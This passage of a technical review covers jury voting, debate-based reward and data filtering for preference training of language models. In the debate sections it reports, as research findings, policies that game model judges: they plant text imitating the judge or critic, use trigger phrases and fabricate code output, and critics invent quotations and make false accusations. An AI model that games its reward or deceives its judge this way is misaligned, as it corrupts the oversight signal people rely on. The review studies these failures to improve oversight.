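Voudouris and colleagues suggest a jury of diverse judges as a remedy. A debater who exploits one person's misconception should have more trouble persuading three people who don't share it. Voting helps if judges are right more often than not and make independent errors. If each judge is right 57.6% of the time, the majority is right 61% of the time with three judges and 94% with 101. But if judges share an error and each is right only 44.4% of the time, adding judges makes the wrong answer more likely to win, with the majority right 42% of the time for three judges and 13% for 101.

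After the experiment, Carro and colleagues sorted their participants into 72 juries of three. The members of each jury had read the same debate but never spoke to each other. With votes weighted by confidence, the juries' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it (p = .028), the best human result in the study. With simple majority voting, it rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. After the debate, weighted voting produced only two more correct verdicts than majority voting, so the weighting may not have helped.

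The improvement looks different once the groups are separated by their members' original beliefs.

| | False general belief | True general belief |
|---|---|---|
| One person, before debate | 20.0% | 61.7% |
| One person, after debate | 44.4% | 70.2% |
| Weighted vote of three, before debate | 19.4% | 72.2% |
| Weighted vote of three, after debate | 44.4% | 86.1% |

For groups, the columns refer to the belief that most members held. The individual and group figures come from overlapping but different sets of people, so small differences between them don't mean much. Still, after a debate, voting seems to have helped people who started with the true belief but not those who started with the false one. Arithmetically, this is expected when one set of judges is right more than 50% of the time and the other less.

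By design, half of the groups had a majority with the false belief. If nearly everyone shares a misconception, most juries would have such a majority, and the 65.3% figure would be too high. A developer could look for jurors with different beliefs, but would first have to know which misconception matters.

Discussion didn't make the jurors more accurate either. In separate sessions, participants discussed the debate in small groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0% after reading the debate and 62.2% after the discussion. When participants instead exchanged arguments with two AI models, accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%. Neither change was significant.

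Model juries show more clearly that adding jurors helps little when they are too similar. *SLMJury* (2026) formed every possible three-judge jury from five small models that checked whether answers were correct. The best jury scored 89.61%, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. Three judges who were each 89% accurate and made independent mistakes would reach about 97%, but these models mostly made the same mistakes.

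Carro's model juries had a similar problem. In three-member panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies, jurors in the minority tended to give in to the majority during discussion. Those with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while those with the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time. Forcing the panel to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member panels of different models from 58.3% to 64.3%, and wrong minorities in these panels changed their minds more often than right ones. This supports the case for diversity, but the models also had different personas, so it isn't clear which kind of diversity was responsible. The study didn't test voting with diverse panels.

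### Whether debate removes shared errors

Debate can remove a shared error if the opponent can offer a correction that the judge understands. The best example is the participants in Carro's study who held a false belief. Before the debate, their choices would have taught a reward model to give the false statement a margin of ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39. After it, the margin would have been ln(0.556/0.444) = 0.22. The participants still favored the false statement, but debate had removed most of the error without anyone telling the debaters what the judges believed.

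Debate shifts other errors from judging the answer to judging the argument. Instead of choosing between two whole proofs, a judge may have to decide whether a debater has answered an objection, and that judgment has its own biases. In Liu's experiment, judges favored the side with more words or more jargon. Suppose a rater doesn't see why a proof can't assume its own conclusion. If Proof B's debater replies that n must equal 3m because n² is a multiple of 3, that will sound like an answer to her, and she will again side with Proof B. Because the proof survived an objection, she may be more confident than before the debate.

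## Debate as a source of reward

Debate can also supply the reward that trains a model. One model answers a question, another argues about the answer, and the judge's verdict becomes the first model's reward. A training run needs far more verdicts than people could give, so these experiments use language models as judges in place of human raters. The judges are weaker than the models they judge. The questions have known answers, so researchers can check the verdicts. Most of these judges approve or reject one answer at a time instead of comparing two.

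### Labels from a weak judge and a strong critic

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) measured the quality of such labels without training a model on them. A proposer solves a problem, and a critic reads the solution and argues that it is right or wrong. After further speeches from both sides, a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. The critic may agree with the proposer, so neither side has to defend an assigned answer. The baseline is consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own solution.

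The team used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. They scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of one score for recognizing right answers and another for recognizing wrong ones, which penalizes a judge that approves everything. If 60.8% of the answers were right, such a judge would be correct 60.8% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

| Debater / judge | Task | Answer only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
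|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points in the first three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. The gain for the larger Qwen pairing shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler judge prompt, because the judge did better under consultancy. In the pairings where debate helped, a single critique worked as well as a full debate, and the two formats led to the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time.

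Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. Where debate helped, the critic had a clear advantage, and the judge checked the claims itself in at least 91% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. Where debate didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once a critic was involved. For gpt-oss, the rate of checking fell from 82% with consultancy to 31% with debate.

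The first condition makes sense because a judge has little to gain from a critic that is no better than the judge. The evidence for the second is weaker. Both conditions failed in the same two of the five pairings, so the results can't show whether checking matters separately. The checks may also have had little effect. In a later update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) reports that the judge in the larger Qwen pairing had a recall (roughly, how often it reached the right verdict) of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. That drop is larger than in either pairing that didn't improve. Some of it is probably because questions that fool the critic are also harder for the judge, but the team suspects that the judges were mostly agreeing with the critics without really checking.

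With gpt-oss on mathematics, the judge scored 0.750 when it saw only the answer, 0.682 with consultancy, and 0.746 with debate. The update also counts this as a success because debate beat consultancy, but debate only undid the harm from letting the proposer defend its answer.

A judge that mostly adopts the critic's verdict adds little to it, like a rater who copies an assistant. Using a stronger judge removes most of debate's advantage over consultancy. When Elasky's team replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model, the consultancy score rose from 0.692 to 0.805, while the debate score stayed about the same. Developers would want a weak judge mainly when they don't trust the stronger model's verdicts. Elasky's critics gave little reason for distrust, because nobody had trained them to win.

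### Why approving a wrong answer does more harm

Debate helped mainly by making judges less likely to approve wrong answers. Elasky and colleagues report that these false positives fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points in the three pairings where debate helped, while false negatives (right answers that the judge rejects) stayed about level. Those figures seem to be shares of all verdicts. As a share of wrong answers, false positives fell by roughly 23 to 28 points, calculated from the accuracy figures in the update.

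Whether false positives are worse depends on whether they follow a pattern. If errors are random, what matters is

J = (share of right answers approved) − (share of wrong answers approved)

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows mathematically that, in a simplified model of reinforcement learning, the policy improves when J is above 0, gets worse when J is below 0, and has no tendency either way at 0. Approving 10% more of the wrong answers (false positives) reduces J by as much as rejecting 10% more of the right ones (false negatives). Experiments show only a modest difference between the effects of these two errors. In a coding experiment included in *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi's (2026) survey of reward errors, the policy scored 20.8 with accurate rewards. With J at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

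The difference is much larger when a policy can learn to trigger the errors. Suppose a judge approves 90% of right answers and rejects wrong ones, except that it approves any answer containing a certain phrase. A policy that solves every problem earns an average reward of 0.9, while one that always writes the phrase earns 1. The judge may approve few wrong answers at first, because the phrase is rare, but training makes the phrase common. If the judge instead rejects every right answer written as a fraction, the policy can learn to write decimals, but it still has to solve the problem to earn the reward.

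Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained a model on arithmetic problems using an accurate checker to which they added errors. When the checker rejected right answers in a particular format, the model dropped the format and eventually did about as well as with accurate rewards. When the checker approved anything containing the word "Certainly", accuracy leveled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for accurate rewards. When it approved anything containing "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, because the model learned to write Python-like code followed by a made-up result instead of doing the arithmetic.

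These errors were artificial and chosen to be easy to exploit. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) cautions that its experiments don't establish that false positives are intrinsically more harmful. But exploitable errors also occur in judges that nobody has tampered with. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy trained against a language-model judge that eventually produced "Thought Process:" as 94% of its outputs, because the judge approved it.

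### Training against a judge

A judge that gives good labels at first may give bad ones as the policy changes. Gupta and Joshi cite a model judge that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's.

Early work on training debaters measured the judge's accuracy. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) had copies of a small model debate each other about stories that the judge couldn't read. They used a variant of DPO to train the model to produce winning speeches. This made the judge 4 percentage points more accurate, while training a consultant produced no such gain. Refutation seems to have contributed little, since the judge was right 77% of the time with debates and 75% of the time when it read arguments from both sides but neither side had seen the other's. The researchers assigned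 the debaters their answers, so the experiment couldn't show whether debate improves a model's own answers.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested that directly. Their team overlaps with the one that found mixed results for debate without hidden texts in 2024. The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen throughout. The training worked as follows:

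1. The policy, playing a solver called Alice, writes a solution to a competition-style mathematics problem.
2. The same policy, playing a critic called Bob, writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. It does this eight times.
4. Alice's reward is r, the share of votes in her favor, and Bob's is 1 − r. If six of the eight votes favor Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.
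5. Reinforcement learning updates the policy in both roles.

In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that the developer keeps only Alice's first answer after training, so it would be acceptable for Bob to lie as long as this made Alice's solutions better.

In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution, with no critic. Reward kept rising, but accuracy peaked and then fell, as did the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained text made to look like it came from the judge or the critic. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With debate, the correlation stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy leveled off instead of falling.

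Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with debate, 72.6% for the baseline without debate, and 77.3% when the reward came from the true answers instead of the judge. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on true answers. The gain is only about 2 points, from four debate runs and three baseline runs, and the 77.3% figure comes from a single run. Kenton and colleagues also used the true answers to find each peak. A developer without those answers couldn't tell when to stop training, so the researchers care more about accuracy not falling than about the higher peak.

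It is hard to say how much of that delay was due to the critic, though. For stability, the debate runs used a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. The debate policy therefore had less chance to exploit the judge in the same number of steps. The three baseline runs differed only in their random seeds, so they don't show how long accuracy would have lasted with slower training. The critic probably did help, since the baseline's main tricks never became dominant in the debate runs.

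The team also tried a weaker judge that couldn't reason before answering and had to respond in fewer than 50 words. One critique was not enough to keep this judge's verdicts stable. Letting Alice reply to the critique helped, and accuracy nearly matched what the normal judge achieved with one critique. The reply made no difference with the normal judge.

This fits Elasky's finding that rebuttals add little, since Elasky's critics hadn't learned to bluff. Against the weak judge, Kenton's critics invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem, which gave rebuttals more to correct. Alice's replies were also flawed, with bold text, capitals and accusations against Bob, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics after reading them.

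### When the critic exploits the judge

In early runs without a limit on critiques, the critic, Bob, wrote long critiques and won on almost every problem because the judge favored length, and accuracy collapsed. If the critic always wins, Alice gets a reward of 0 for both right and wrong solutions, so she has nothing to learn from.

Kenton and colleagues fixed this with limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and penalties for going over. They think critics would hack the judge without a restriction like this. The limit also prevents the critic from explaining a subtle error at length.

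Even with the limit, the reward overrode the instructions. One prompt told Bob to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training but rarely by the end. He learned to point out steps that Alice had skipped, but also to quibble about the wording of the problem.

Another team ran a similar experiment in 2026 and got a different result. The solver became more accurate than one trained without a critic, but the judge became worse. Critics learned to attack every solution in harsh language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In a version where the critic spoke twice, it learned to say that the solution looked right and then condemn it in the final turn.

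The solver could keep improving because a solution only has to receive more reward than other solutions to the same problem. If the judge approves 20% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, J is still 0.15, and the solver still learns to prefer right answers. The critic's tricks mostly caused false rejections, which do less harm than false approvals that a solver can exploit.

Kenton and colleagues suggest that the other team's problems were too easy. The policy could already solve and judge most of them, so that team weakened it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. The other team blamed the rules, under which the critic gains from every rejection and has the last word. Both are also true of Kenton's main experiment, so the rules alone can't explain the difference. That experiment's tight word limit and stronger judge seem more likely to explain it. Kenton's critics came to dominate when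 there was no word limit, and the other team saw a slower decline with a stronger judge. But the two experiments also differed in their models, data and prompts, and nobody has changed these one at a time.

It isn't clear that developers need to train the critic. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by generating 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then selecting the ones that did best with a judge. On programming problems, selecting solutions with the judge alone lowered accuracy. Adding a critic prevented this, but selecting stronger critiques gave almost no further benefit. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found in preliminary runs that a frozen critic was no better than none, and concluded that the critic must train alongside the solver.

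Arcadia's main experiments used only 28 questions, and picking the best of ten or twenty samples can't produce a trick the model wouldn't already try. A frozen critic may be good enough until the solver learns what the critic misses. More complicated protocols can also go wrong in training. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou used reinforcement learning to test prover–estimator debate, which was designed for arguments whose errors neither side can find. They report misaligned incentives even though the rewards followed the theory.

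### What carries over to raters at chance

An opponent who points out bad answers should make a judge's systematic errors harder to exploit, whether the judge is a person or a model. But these model judges started well above chance. Flash Lite could solve about 67% of Kenton's problems on its own, and even the lowest answer-only score in Elasky's table shows some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

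Suppose a rater can't tell right solutions from wrong ones and approves half of each, so J is 0. If she follows an honest critic that is right 80% of the time, she approves 80% of right solutions and 20% of wrong ones, and J rises to 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. But Kenton's training rewarded the critic for every rejection. If the critic ends up objecting to every solution, a rater who follows it rejects everything, and J is 0 again. Her labels are then useful only if she can tell sound objections from unsound ones.

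A critic that can identify correct solutions can't necessarily convince a judge. Kenton's team used the true answers to train one critic to classify solutions, and it learned to do this well. They rewarded another for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, and it improved only slowly. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too hard to change. People might be easier to convince, but that would also help a misleading critic.

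Asking the judge to compare solutions, as raters do in preference training, may make the judge easier to exploit. In a preliminary test without a critic, Kenton's team showed the judge two solutions and rewarded the one it preferred. The policy learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge graded solutions one at a time, because the judge chose on grounds other than correctness. The team had hoped that seeing a correct solution would make a wrong one less convincing. The test covered only one kind of judge and one kind of problem, but it is the closest of these experiments to ordinary preference data.

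The researchers also used known answers to see that accuracy collapsed without a word limit and to check that the limits worked, though they didn't use these answers as rewards in the debate runs. On a task without gold labels, a developer who saw the critic winning more often couldn't tell whether it was finding more errors or fooling the judge. The developer could tune the rules on mathematics and hope that they also work for, say, research proposals, but Kenton and colleagues warn that persuasive arguments may be much harder to tell from sound ones in such fields.

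Even in mathematics, a known answer doesn't show whether the reasoning behind it is valid. Kenton's judges decided only whether the final answer was correct. Proof A and Proof B end with the same true theorem, so a judge who applied that standard without error would give the circular proof full reward.

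## Filtering and down-weighting hard comparisons

Critiques and debate are meant to improve the rater's choice. A developer can also leave the choice alone and reduce how much it counts in training, which takes far less effort. The simplest way is to delete the comparison. Other methods keep it but soften the label, adjust the loss for an assumed error rate, or lower the comparison's weight. Most of these methods assume that raters who can't judge a comparison are guessing. If the raters share an error instead, some of the methods make the training results worse.

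### Deleting, recording a tie and smoothing

Write L(A, B) for the usual loss when a rater picks A over B, which is −log sigmoid(r_A − r_B). Suppose the interface lets a rater who can't choose between Proof A and Proof B record a tie. The developer can then train on

tie loss = ½ L(A, B) + ½ L(B, A)

This loss is smallest at a margin of 0, and it pulls the margin there as strongly as coin-flip labels do on average. It avoids the random variation in those labels, so a small dataset is less likely to create accidental preferences.

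A rater who marks a tie may mean "these are equally good" or "I can't tell", and only the first is a reason to give both responses the same score. If a reward model already scores Proof B lower because of its circular step, training on ties from raters who missed that step will shrink a correct margin. Deleting those comparisons leaves that margin unchanged. An interface with a separate button for each meaning would let the developer train on the first kind of tie and drop the second.

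Label smoothing treats every label as slightly doubtful:

smoothed loss = (1 − e) L(chosen, rejected) + e L(rejected, chosen)

Here e is the assumed error rate. With e at 10%, a single label can't push the margin beyond ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20, whereas the usual loss would push it towards infinity. This cap limits memorisation. But random errors already shrink the margins, and smoothing shrinks them further. If one response should win every time and 10% of the labels are wrong, the fitted margin is 2.20 without smoothing and 1.52 with it.

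### Correcting for a known error rate

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the second term instead of adding it:

corrected loss = [(1 − e) L(chosen, rejected) − e L(rejected, chosen)] / (1 − 2e)

Averaged over random errors, the corrected loss equals the loss on clean labels. For a pair with a margin of 0 and an error rate of 40%, a clean label would push the margin in the right direction with a force of 0.5. The corrected loss pushes with a force of 2.5 in whichever direction the label points. Since 60% of labels point the right way, the average push is 0.6 × 2.5 − 0.4 × 2.5 = 0.5, the same as with a clean label.

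Every push, including the wrong ones, is five times as strong as under the usual loss, so the variance is 25 times as large. In general, the variance grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e)², and Ray Chowdhury and colleagues show that the number of comparisons needed grows by roughly the same factor.

A developer who knows the error rate e for each kind of comparison can use the standard statistical rule of weighting each estimate by the inverse of its variance. For random errors, the weight is (1 − 2e)².

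| Error rate | Comparisons needed to match one clean one | Ideal weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 | 0.64 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 0.36 |
| 30% | 6.3 | 0.16 |
| 40% | 25 | 0.04 |
| 45% | 100 | 0.01 |
| 50% | No number is enough | 0 |

When raters perform at chance, the ideal weight for a comparison is zero, which is equivalent to deleting it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* makes the same point with the corrected loss, whose denominator is zero at an error rate of 50%, so no learning is possible.

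Ray Chowdhury's team tested the corrected loss by training GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, using 10,000 comparisons whose labels they reversed with a probability of 40%. A sentiment model scored the resulting reviews. The corrected loss averaged 0.99, the same as training on clean labels, while ordinary DPO averaged 0.88 and smoothing 0.83. But the team had kept only pairs with a clear difference in sentiment, so the comparisons were easy even though many of the labels were wrong.

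The method also assumes one error rate for the whole dataset. The *Guide* suggests that error rates in most real annotation fall between 5% and 20%. The earlier mixture of 20% guesses and 80% good labels has an average error rate of 18%, which is within that range. A developer who enters 18% will apply the same correction to the guesses and the good labels.

### Why the correction backfires on shared errors

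A guess deserves no weight because it contains no information. A shared error contains plenty of information, but about the wrong thing.

In the earlier two-feature example, raters followed assertiveness on 30% of items, and the reward model learned weights of 1.35 on correctness and 0.55 on assertiveness. Training the same model with the corrected loss and an error rate of 10% gives weights of 2.14 and 1.11. The correction assumes that noise has weakened every preference, so it strengthens them all, and here it doubles the weight on assertiveness. If the raters had been guessing on those items, the correct error rate would have been 15%. At that rate the loss has no minimum, and both weights grow for as long as training continues.

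Deleting the comparisons where raters perform at chance would remove the reward for tone, but the developer has to identify them first, and rater agreement doesn't do this reliably. The two raters who favor assertive answers agree 68% of the time, so a developer who assumes their errors are independent will infer an error rate of 20% and give their labels a weight of 0.36, when the correct weight is zero.

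### Predicting how much raters will disagree

A standard reward model has no way to represent the difference between a weak preference that everyone shares and strong preferences that conflict. Zhang and colleagues, who had traced most disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 to taste, built models that can. Each response gets a mean μ and a standard deviation σ instead of one score. The difference between two responses then follows a normal distribution with

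mean = μ_A − μ_B

variance = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

where ρ is higher for pairs that more raters called a tie. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one of up to 1.5 in either direction as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. Training matches the predicted share of each label to the actual share, so ties and slight preferences enter the loss directly.

Suppose the mean difference is 1 in favor of A. With a standard deviation of 1, the model predicts that 69% of raters will prefer A, 24% will call a tie and 7% will prefer B. With a standard deviation of 3, those figures become 57%, 13% and 31%.

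These models predicted preferences about as accurately as standard ones and were better at identifying disputed pairs. Given one seriously disputed pair and one that raters agreed on, they identified the disputed one 61.5% of the time in MultiPref and 58.2% in HelpSteer2, compared with 45.8% and 48.2% for standard models. Another version, which predicted the spread of ratings from 1 to 5, reached 64.8% in HelpSteer2.

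That is still a weak detector for a developer who wants to delete individual comparisons. It also detects only disagreement between raters. If every rater misses the flaw in Proof B, the model will learn a high mean and a small spread, and the comparison will not be flagged.

### Down-weighting shortcuts

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, go after the misleading cue itself. Before training, simple rules produce versions of each chosen response with less formatting, padding or stock phrasing but the same main content. During training, the reward model scores these versions against the same rejected response. If the margin changes a lot, the model was relying on presentation. The sensitivity score s is the average change in the margin, plus a penalty if the stripped version loses. The comparison's weight is then

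w = max(0.1, 1 − s)

If the margin falls from 1.2 to 0.7 when the formatting goes, s is 0.5 and the comparison counts half as much.

This raised accuracy on the hard pairs of RM-Bench, where the better answer is the plainer one, from 41.3% to 50.0% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for an 8-billion-parameter one. Guessing gives 50%, so the smaller model improved only from usually picking the wrong answer to performing at chance.

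The results depend heavily on when the weights are calculated. When Liu and colleagues calculated them once, before training, accuracy on the hard pairs fell to 38.5%, worse than with no weights. They explain that the model hadn't yet learned the shortcuts that the weights were supposed to detect. A developer therefore can't assume that cleaning the data once is enough.

The method also depends on being able to remove the cue without changing the content. Removing the formatting from Proof B leaves a plainly formatted circular proof. If the reward model scores the argument itself highly, the margin barely changes and the comparison keeps its full weight.

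### Deleting what the model finds hard

The best-known experimental case for deletion comes from Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*. Their method, Selective DPO, measures difficulty with the model itself:

1. Split the comparisons at random into two halves and train a model on each half with DPO. Do this three times, which gives six models.
2. Calculate the DPO loss on each comparison using the three models that didn't train on it. The average is the comparison's validation loss.
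3. Train the final policy on the comparisons with the lowest validation loss, starting with the easiest.

In the main experiments, Gao's team trained Selective DPO on the easiest half of UltraFeedback, a standard preference dataset. They tested it on AlpacaEval 2, in which a model judge compares answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Compared with ordinary DPO, Selective DPO raised the win rate from 12.5% to 28.9% for Mistral 7B and from 15.5% to 25.3% for Llama 3 8B. After the benchmark's adjustment for length, the gains shrank to 12.0 and 6.7 points, and Gao's team acknowledge that the method tends to favor longer responses.

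They also tested whether the hard comparisons were mislabeled. Reversing the labels on the hardest 40% didn't repair the damage. Using a reward model to find and reverse suspicious labels changed the win rate by less than a point, as did label smoothing. They conclude that hard comparisons are often correctly labeled but beyond the model's capacity.

The reversal test supports only part of that conclusion. It shows that the hard labels weren't mostly wrong, but it can't rule out guesses, because random labels stay random when reversed. The results for different model sizes are better evidence. On a smaller dataset, the best share of the data to keep was 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for a 7-billion one and 81% for a 14-billion one. Random labels would be as useless to a large model as to a small one, so some of the hard comparisons must have contained information that only the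 larger models could use.

The examples suggest that comparisons can be hard for different reasons. In one of the hardest, a user asked for punctuation to be added to a phrase about a ferry trip. The rejected response did only that, while the preferred one also added a travel essay, so the label looks wrong. A slightly easier comparison, near the point where performance began to decline, involved a sum with a 15-digit number and was labeled correctly. It was hard for the model, but a rater with a calculator could have judged it in seconds.

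### Keeping only the preferred response

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) agrees that DPO handles close comparisons badly but argues that deleting them is wasteful. DPO rewards only the gap in likelihood between the preferred and rejected responses. When the responses are similar, training can widen this gap while making both less likely, which researchers call likelihood displacement.

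Their method, MixDPO, uses ratings that AI models have already given to the responses. If the two ratings differ by at least 0.5, it applies the usual DPO loss. If they are closer, it ignores the rejected response and trains the policy to write the preferred one:

loss = −(1/T) Σ log π(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

where the sum runs over the T tokens (words or pieces of words) of the preferred response. In UltraFeedback, 7,387 of about 61,000 comparisons fell into this second group.

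With Llama 3 8B, MixDPO reached a length-adjusted win rate of 14.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 9.4% for ordinary DPO. On another benchmark, Arena-Hard, it scored 16.6%, below DPO's 20.4%. It also works only when the second group is small. When Pang's team raised the threshold so that about half of the data went into that group, the AlpacaEval figure fell to 3.8%, roughly where the model had started.

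Training only on the preferred response prevents the displacement but doesn't correct the rater's mistake. If the rater wrongly picked Proof B, MixDPO trains the policy to write Proof B and leaves Proof A out of the loss.

Pang and colleagues also cite evidence that filtering out difficult pairs harms performance on tasks related to trustworthiness. The study they cite, *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024), measured safety and helpfulness, not truthfulness, using a dataset with a safety label for every response. Dropping the pairs in which both responses were unsafe raised the share of safe outputs from 71.8% to 80.8% and made the model more helpful. Dropping the pairs in which both were safe raised that share to 95.8% but, unsurprisingly, made the model much less helpful, since those were the pairs whose labels rewarded helpfulness. Those pairs weren't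 close calls or comparisons that raters couldn't judge.

Direct evidence on truthfulness is mixed. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, Pang's team found that Selective DPO scored 0.5 points higher than ordinary DPO with Llama and 7.2 points lower with Mistral. Gao's team had earlier found that it scored 2.1 points lower with Llama and 1.2 points lower with Mistral.

### Hard for the model or hard for the rater

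Neither Selective DPO nor MixDPO tests whether deleting chance-level comparisons helps, because neither measures how accurately people can judge the comparisons. Selective DPO defines "hard" by a model's loss, and MixDPO defines it by AI-given ratings. Both also measure success mainly with model judges, and neither uses human judges.

Validation loss measures how well a model trained on other labels predicts a given label, and an error that raters share is easy to predict. Suppose raters who can't judge correctness pick the assertive response 80% of the time, and the reference models have learned this rate. A label that favors the assertive response then has a loss of −ln(0.8) = 0.22, and a label that favors the hesitant one has a loss of −ln(0.2) = 1.61. A filter that deletes the comparisons with the highest loss will delete those where raters chose the hesitant response, so the remaining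 labels will favor assertiveness more consistently than before.

A gap in AI ratings has the same weakness. If a model judge wrongly rates Proof B far above Proof A, the comparison counts as easy. The two measures also may not pick out the same comparisons. Gao's team found that the gap between GPT-4's ratings predicted validation loss poorly. Pang's team reports a clear correlation between the two but describes it as positive, which taken literally would mean that pairs with larger gaps tended to be harder for the models.

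Judging the trained policies with AI models adds a second problem, because AI models also supplied the ratings behind UltraFeedback's labels. If both sets of models favor long or confident answers, deleting the labels that go against this bias will raise the win rate whether or not the answers improve. Model judges also pick winners where people are divided. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, a model judge picked one in 73.8% of MultiPref's disputed pairs, about the same as the 73.1% for pairs that raters agreed on.

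The choice of judge seems to matter. Pang's team trained Selective DPO models and used GPT-4.1 as the judge. Llama's raw win rate still rose, from 16.8% to 30.4%, but its length-adjusted rate was slightly lower than with ordinary DPO (8.9% compared with 9.4%), and Mistral's was lower too. The two teams' setups may have differed in other ways, so the judge might not explain the whole difference. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers, Gao's tests put Selective DPO below ordinary DPO for all four models, which the AlpacaEval scores alone would not have shown.

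### Comparisons near 50%

Active learning takes the opposite approach. It saves money by choosing which comparisons to send to raters, and it often picks those the model rates near 50%, because the model should learn the most from those labels. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (Houliston, Pace and colleagues, 2024) describes one such method, Active-DPO, which selects the pairs that the policy is most uncertain about.

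Houliston and colleagues' own method instead reduces the influence of uncertain pairs. They note that DPO makes its largest updates where the policy contradicts the label, so an overfitted policy can change a lot in response to a comparison that is a toss-up. The simplest remedy is to subtract an uncertainty score from each response's reward, but the two subtractions cancel if both responses are equally uncertain, as two difficult proofs might be. They therefore prefer to scale each reward by its own uncertainty, which doesn't cancel.

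The two approaches conflict because "uncertain" can describe either the model's prediction or the raters' judgment. If the model gives response A a probability p of winning, the value of a perfectly accurate label is p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5. At that point, random rater errors at rate e multiply the value by (1 − 2e)². The label's value is then 0.25 × 0.64 = 0.16 if raters are 90% accurate, and zero if they are guessing.

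| | Raters can tell | Raters can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Model is near 50% | The model doesn't know yet, so collect labels | Labels add noise or a shared error, so leave them out or get the raters help |
| Model is confident | Labels mostly confirm what it knows or correct a mistake | Labels may wear away a correct preference |

The 15-digit sum belongs in the top left, where it makes sense to collect labels through active learning and may be a mistake to delete comparisons with Selective DPO. Two research-level proofs may belong in the top right, where active learning can waste a lot of money. Random labels keep the model's prediction near 50%, so active learning keeps selecting the same comparison for more labels.

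A developer can't tell from the model's probability alone which column a comparison is in. One way to find out is to add expert labels to the earlier test for guessing, and train one copy of the model on the raters' labels and another on the experts'. If the model learns from the experts' labels but not from the raters', the raters were probably guessing. If it learns from neither, the comparisons may be too hard for the model to learn from, or the experts may be guessing too. If the copy trained on the raters' labels gets better at predicting the raters' choices but not the experts', the raters share an error, and a filter based on the model's loss would keep the comparisons that contain it.

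## Does down-weighting give up on the hardest tasks?

If a developer deletes every comparison of research-level proofs, the labels on those comparisons can't do harm, but users will still ask the finished model for such proofs. The reward model may also have to score them during reinforcement learning, using what it learned from easier subjects such as recipes and school algebra. The policy's behavior on the hardest tasks then depends on how well training on easier ones carries over.

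Down-weighting also tends to affect a larger share of the data as models improve, because better models produce responses that are harder to tell apart. A developer who deletes every kind of comparison that raters judge with less than 60% accuracy might remove a few research-level questions for a weak model but far more for a strong one.

One response is to drop the labels anyway. A label barely better than chance should get almost no weight, and the same money would buy more good labels on easier items. A model that is already good at mathematics may need only a few easy examples to learn to prefer valid proofs.

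Another option is to keep the labels. Labels that are right 55% of the time still contain some information, and a model can average over thousands of them. In Wu's corruption experiment, reversing the labels on the closest pairs nearly destroyed the signal, so those labels must have contained some information.

The argument for spending more on hard items is that easy items may not determine what the model does on hard ones, no matter how many easy items the developer collects.

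### Two rules that easy comparisons can't tell apart

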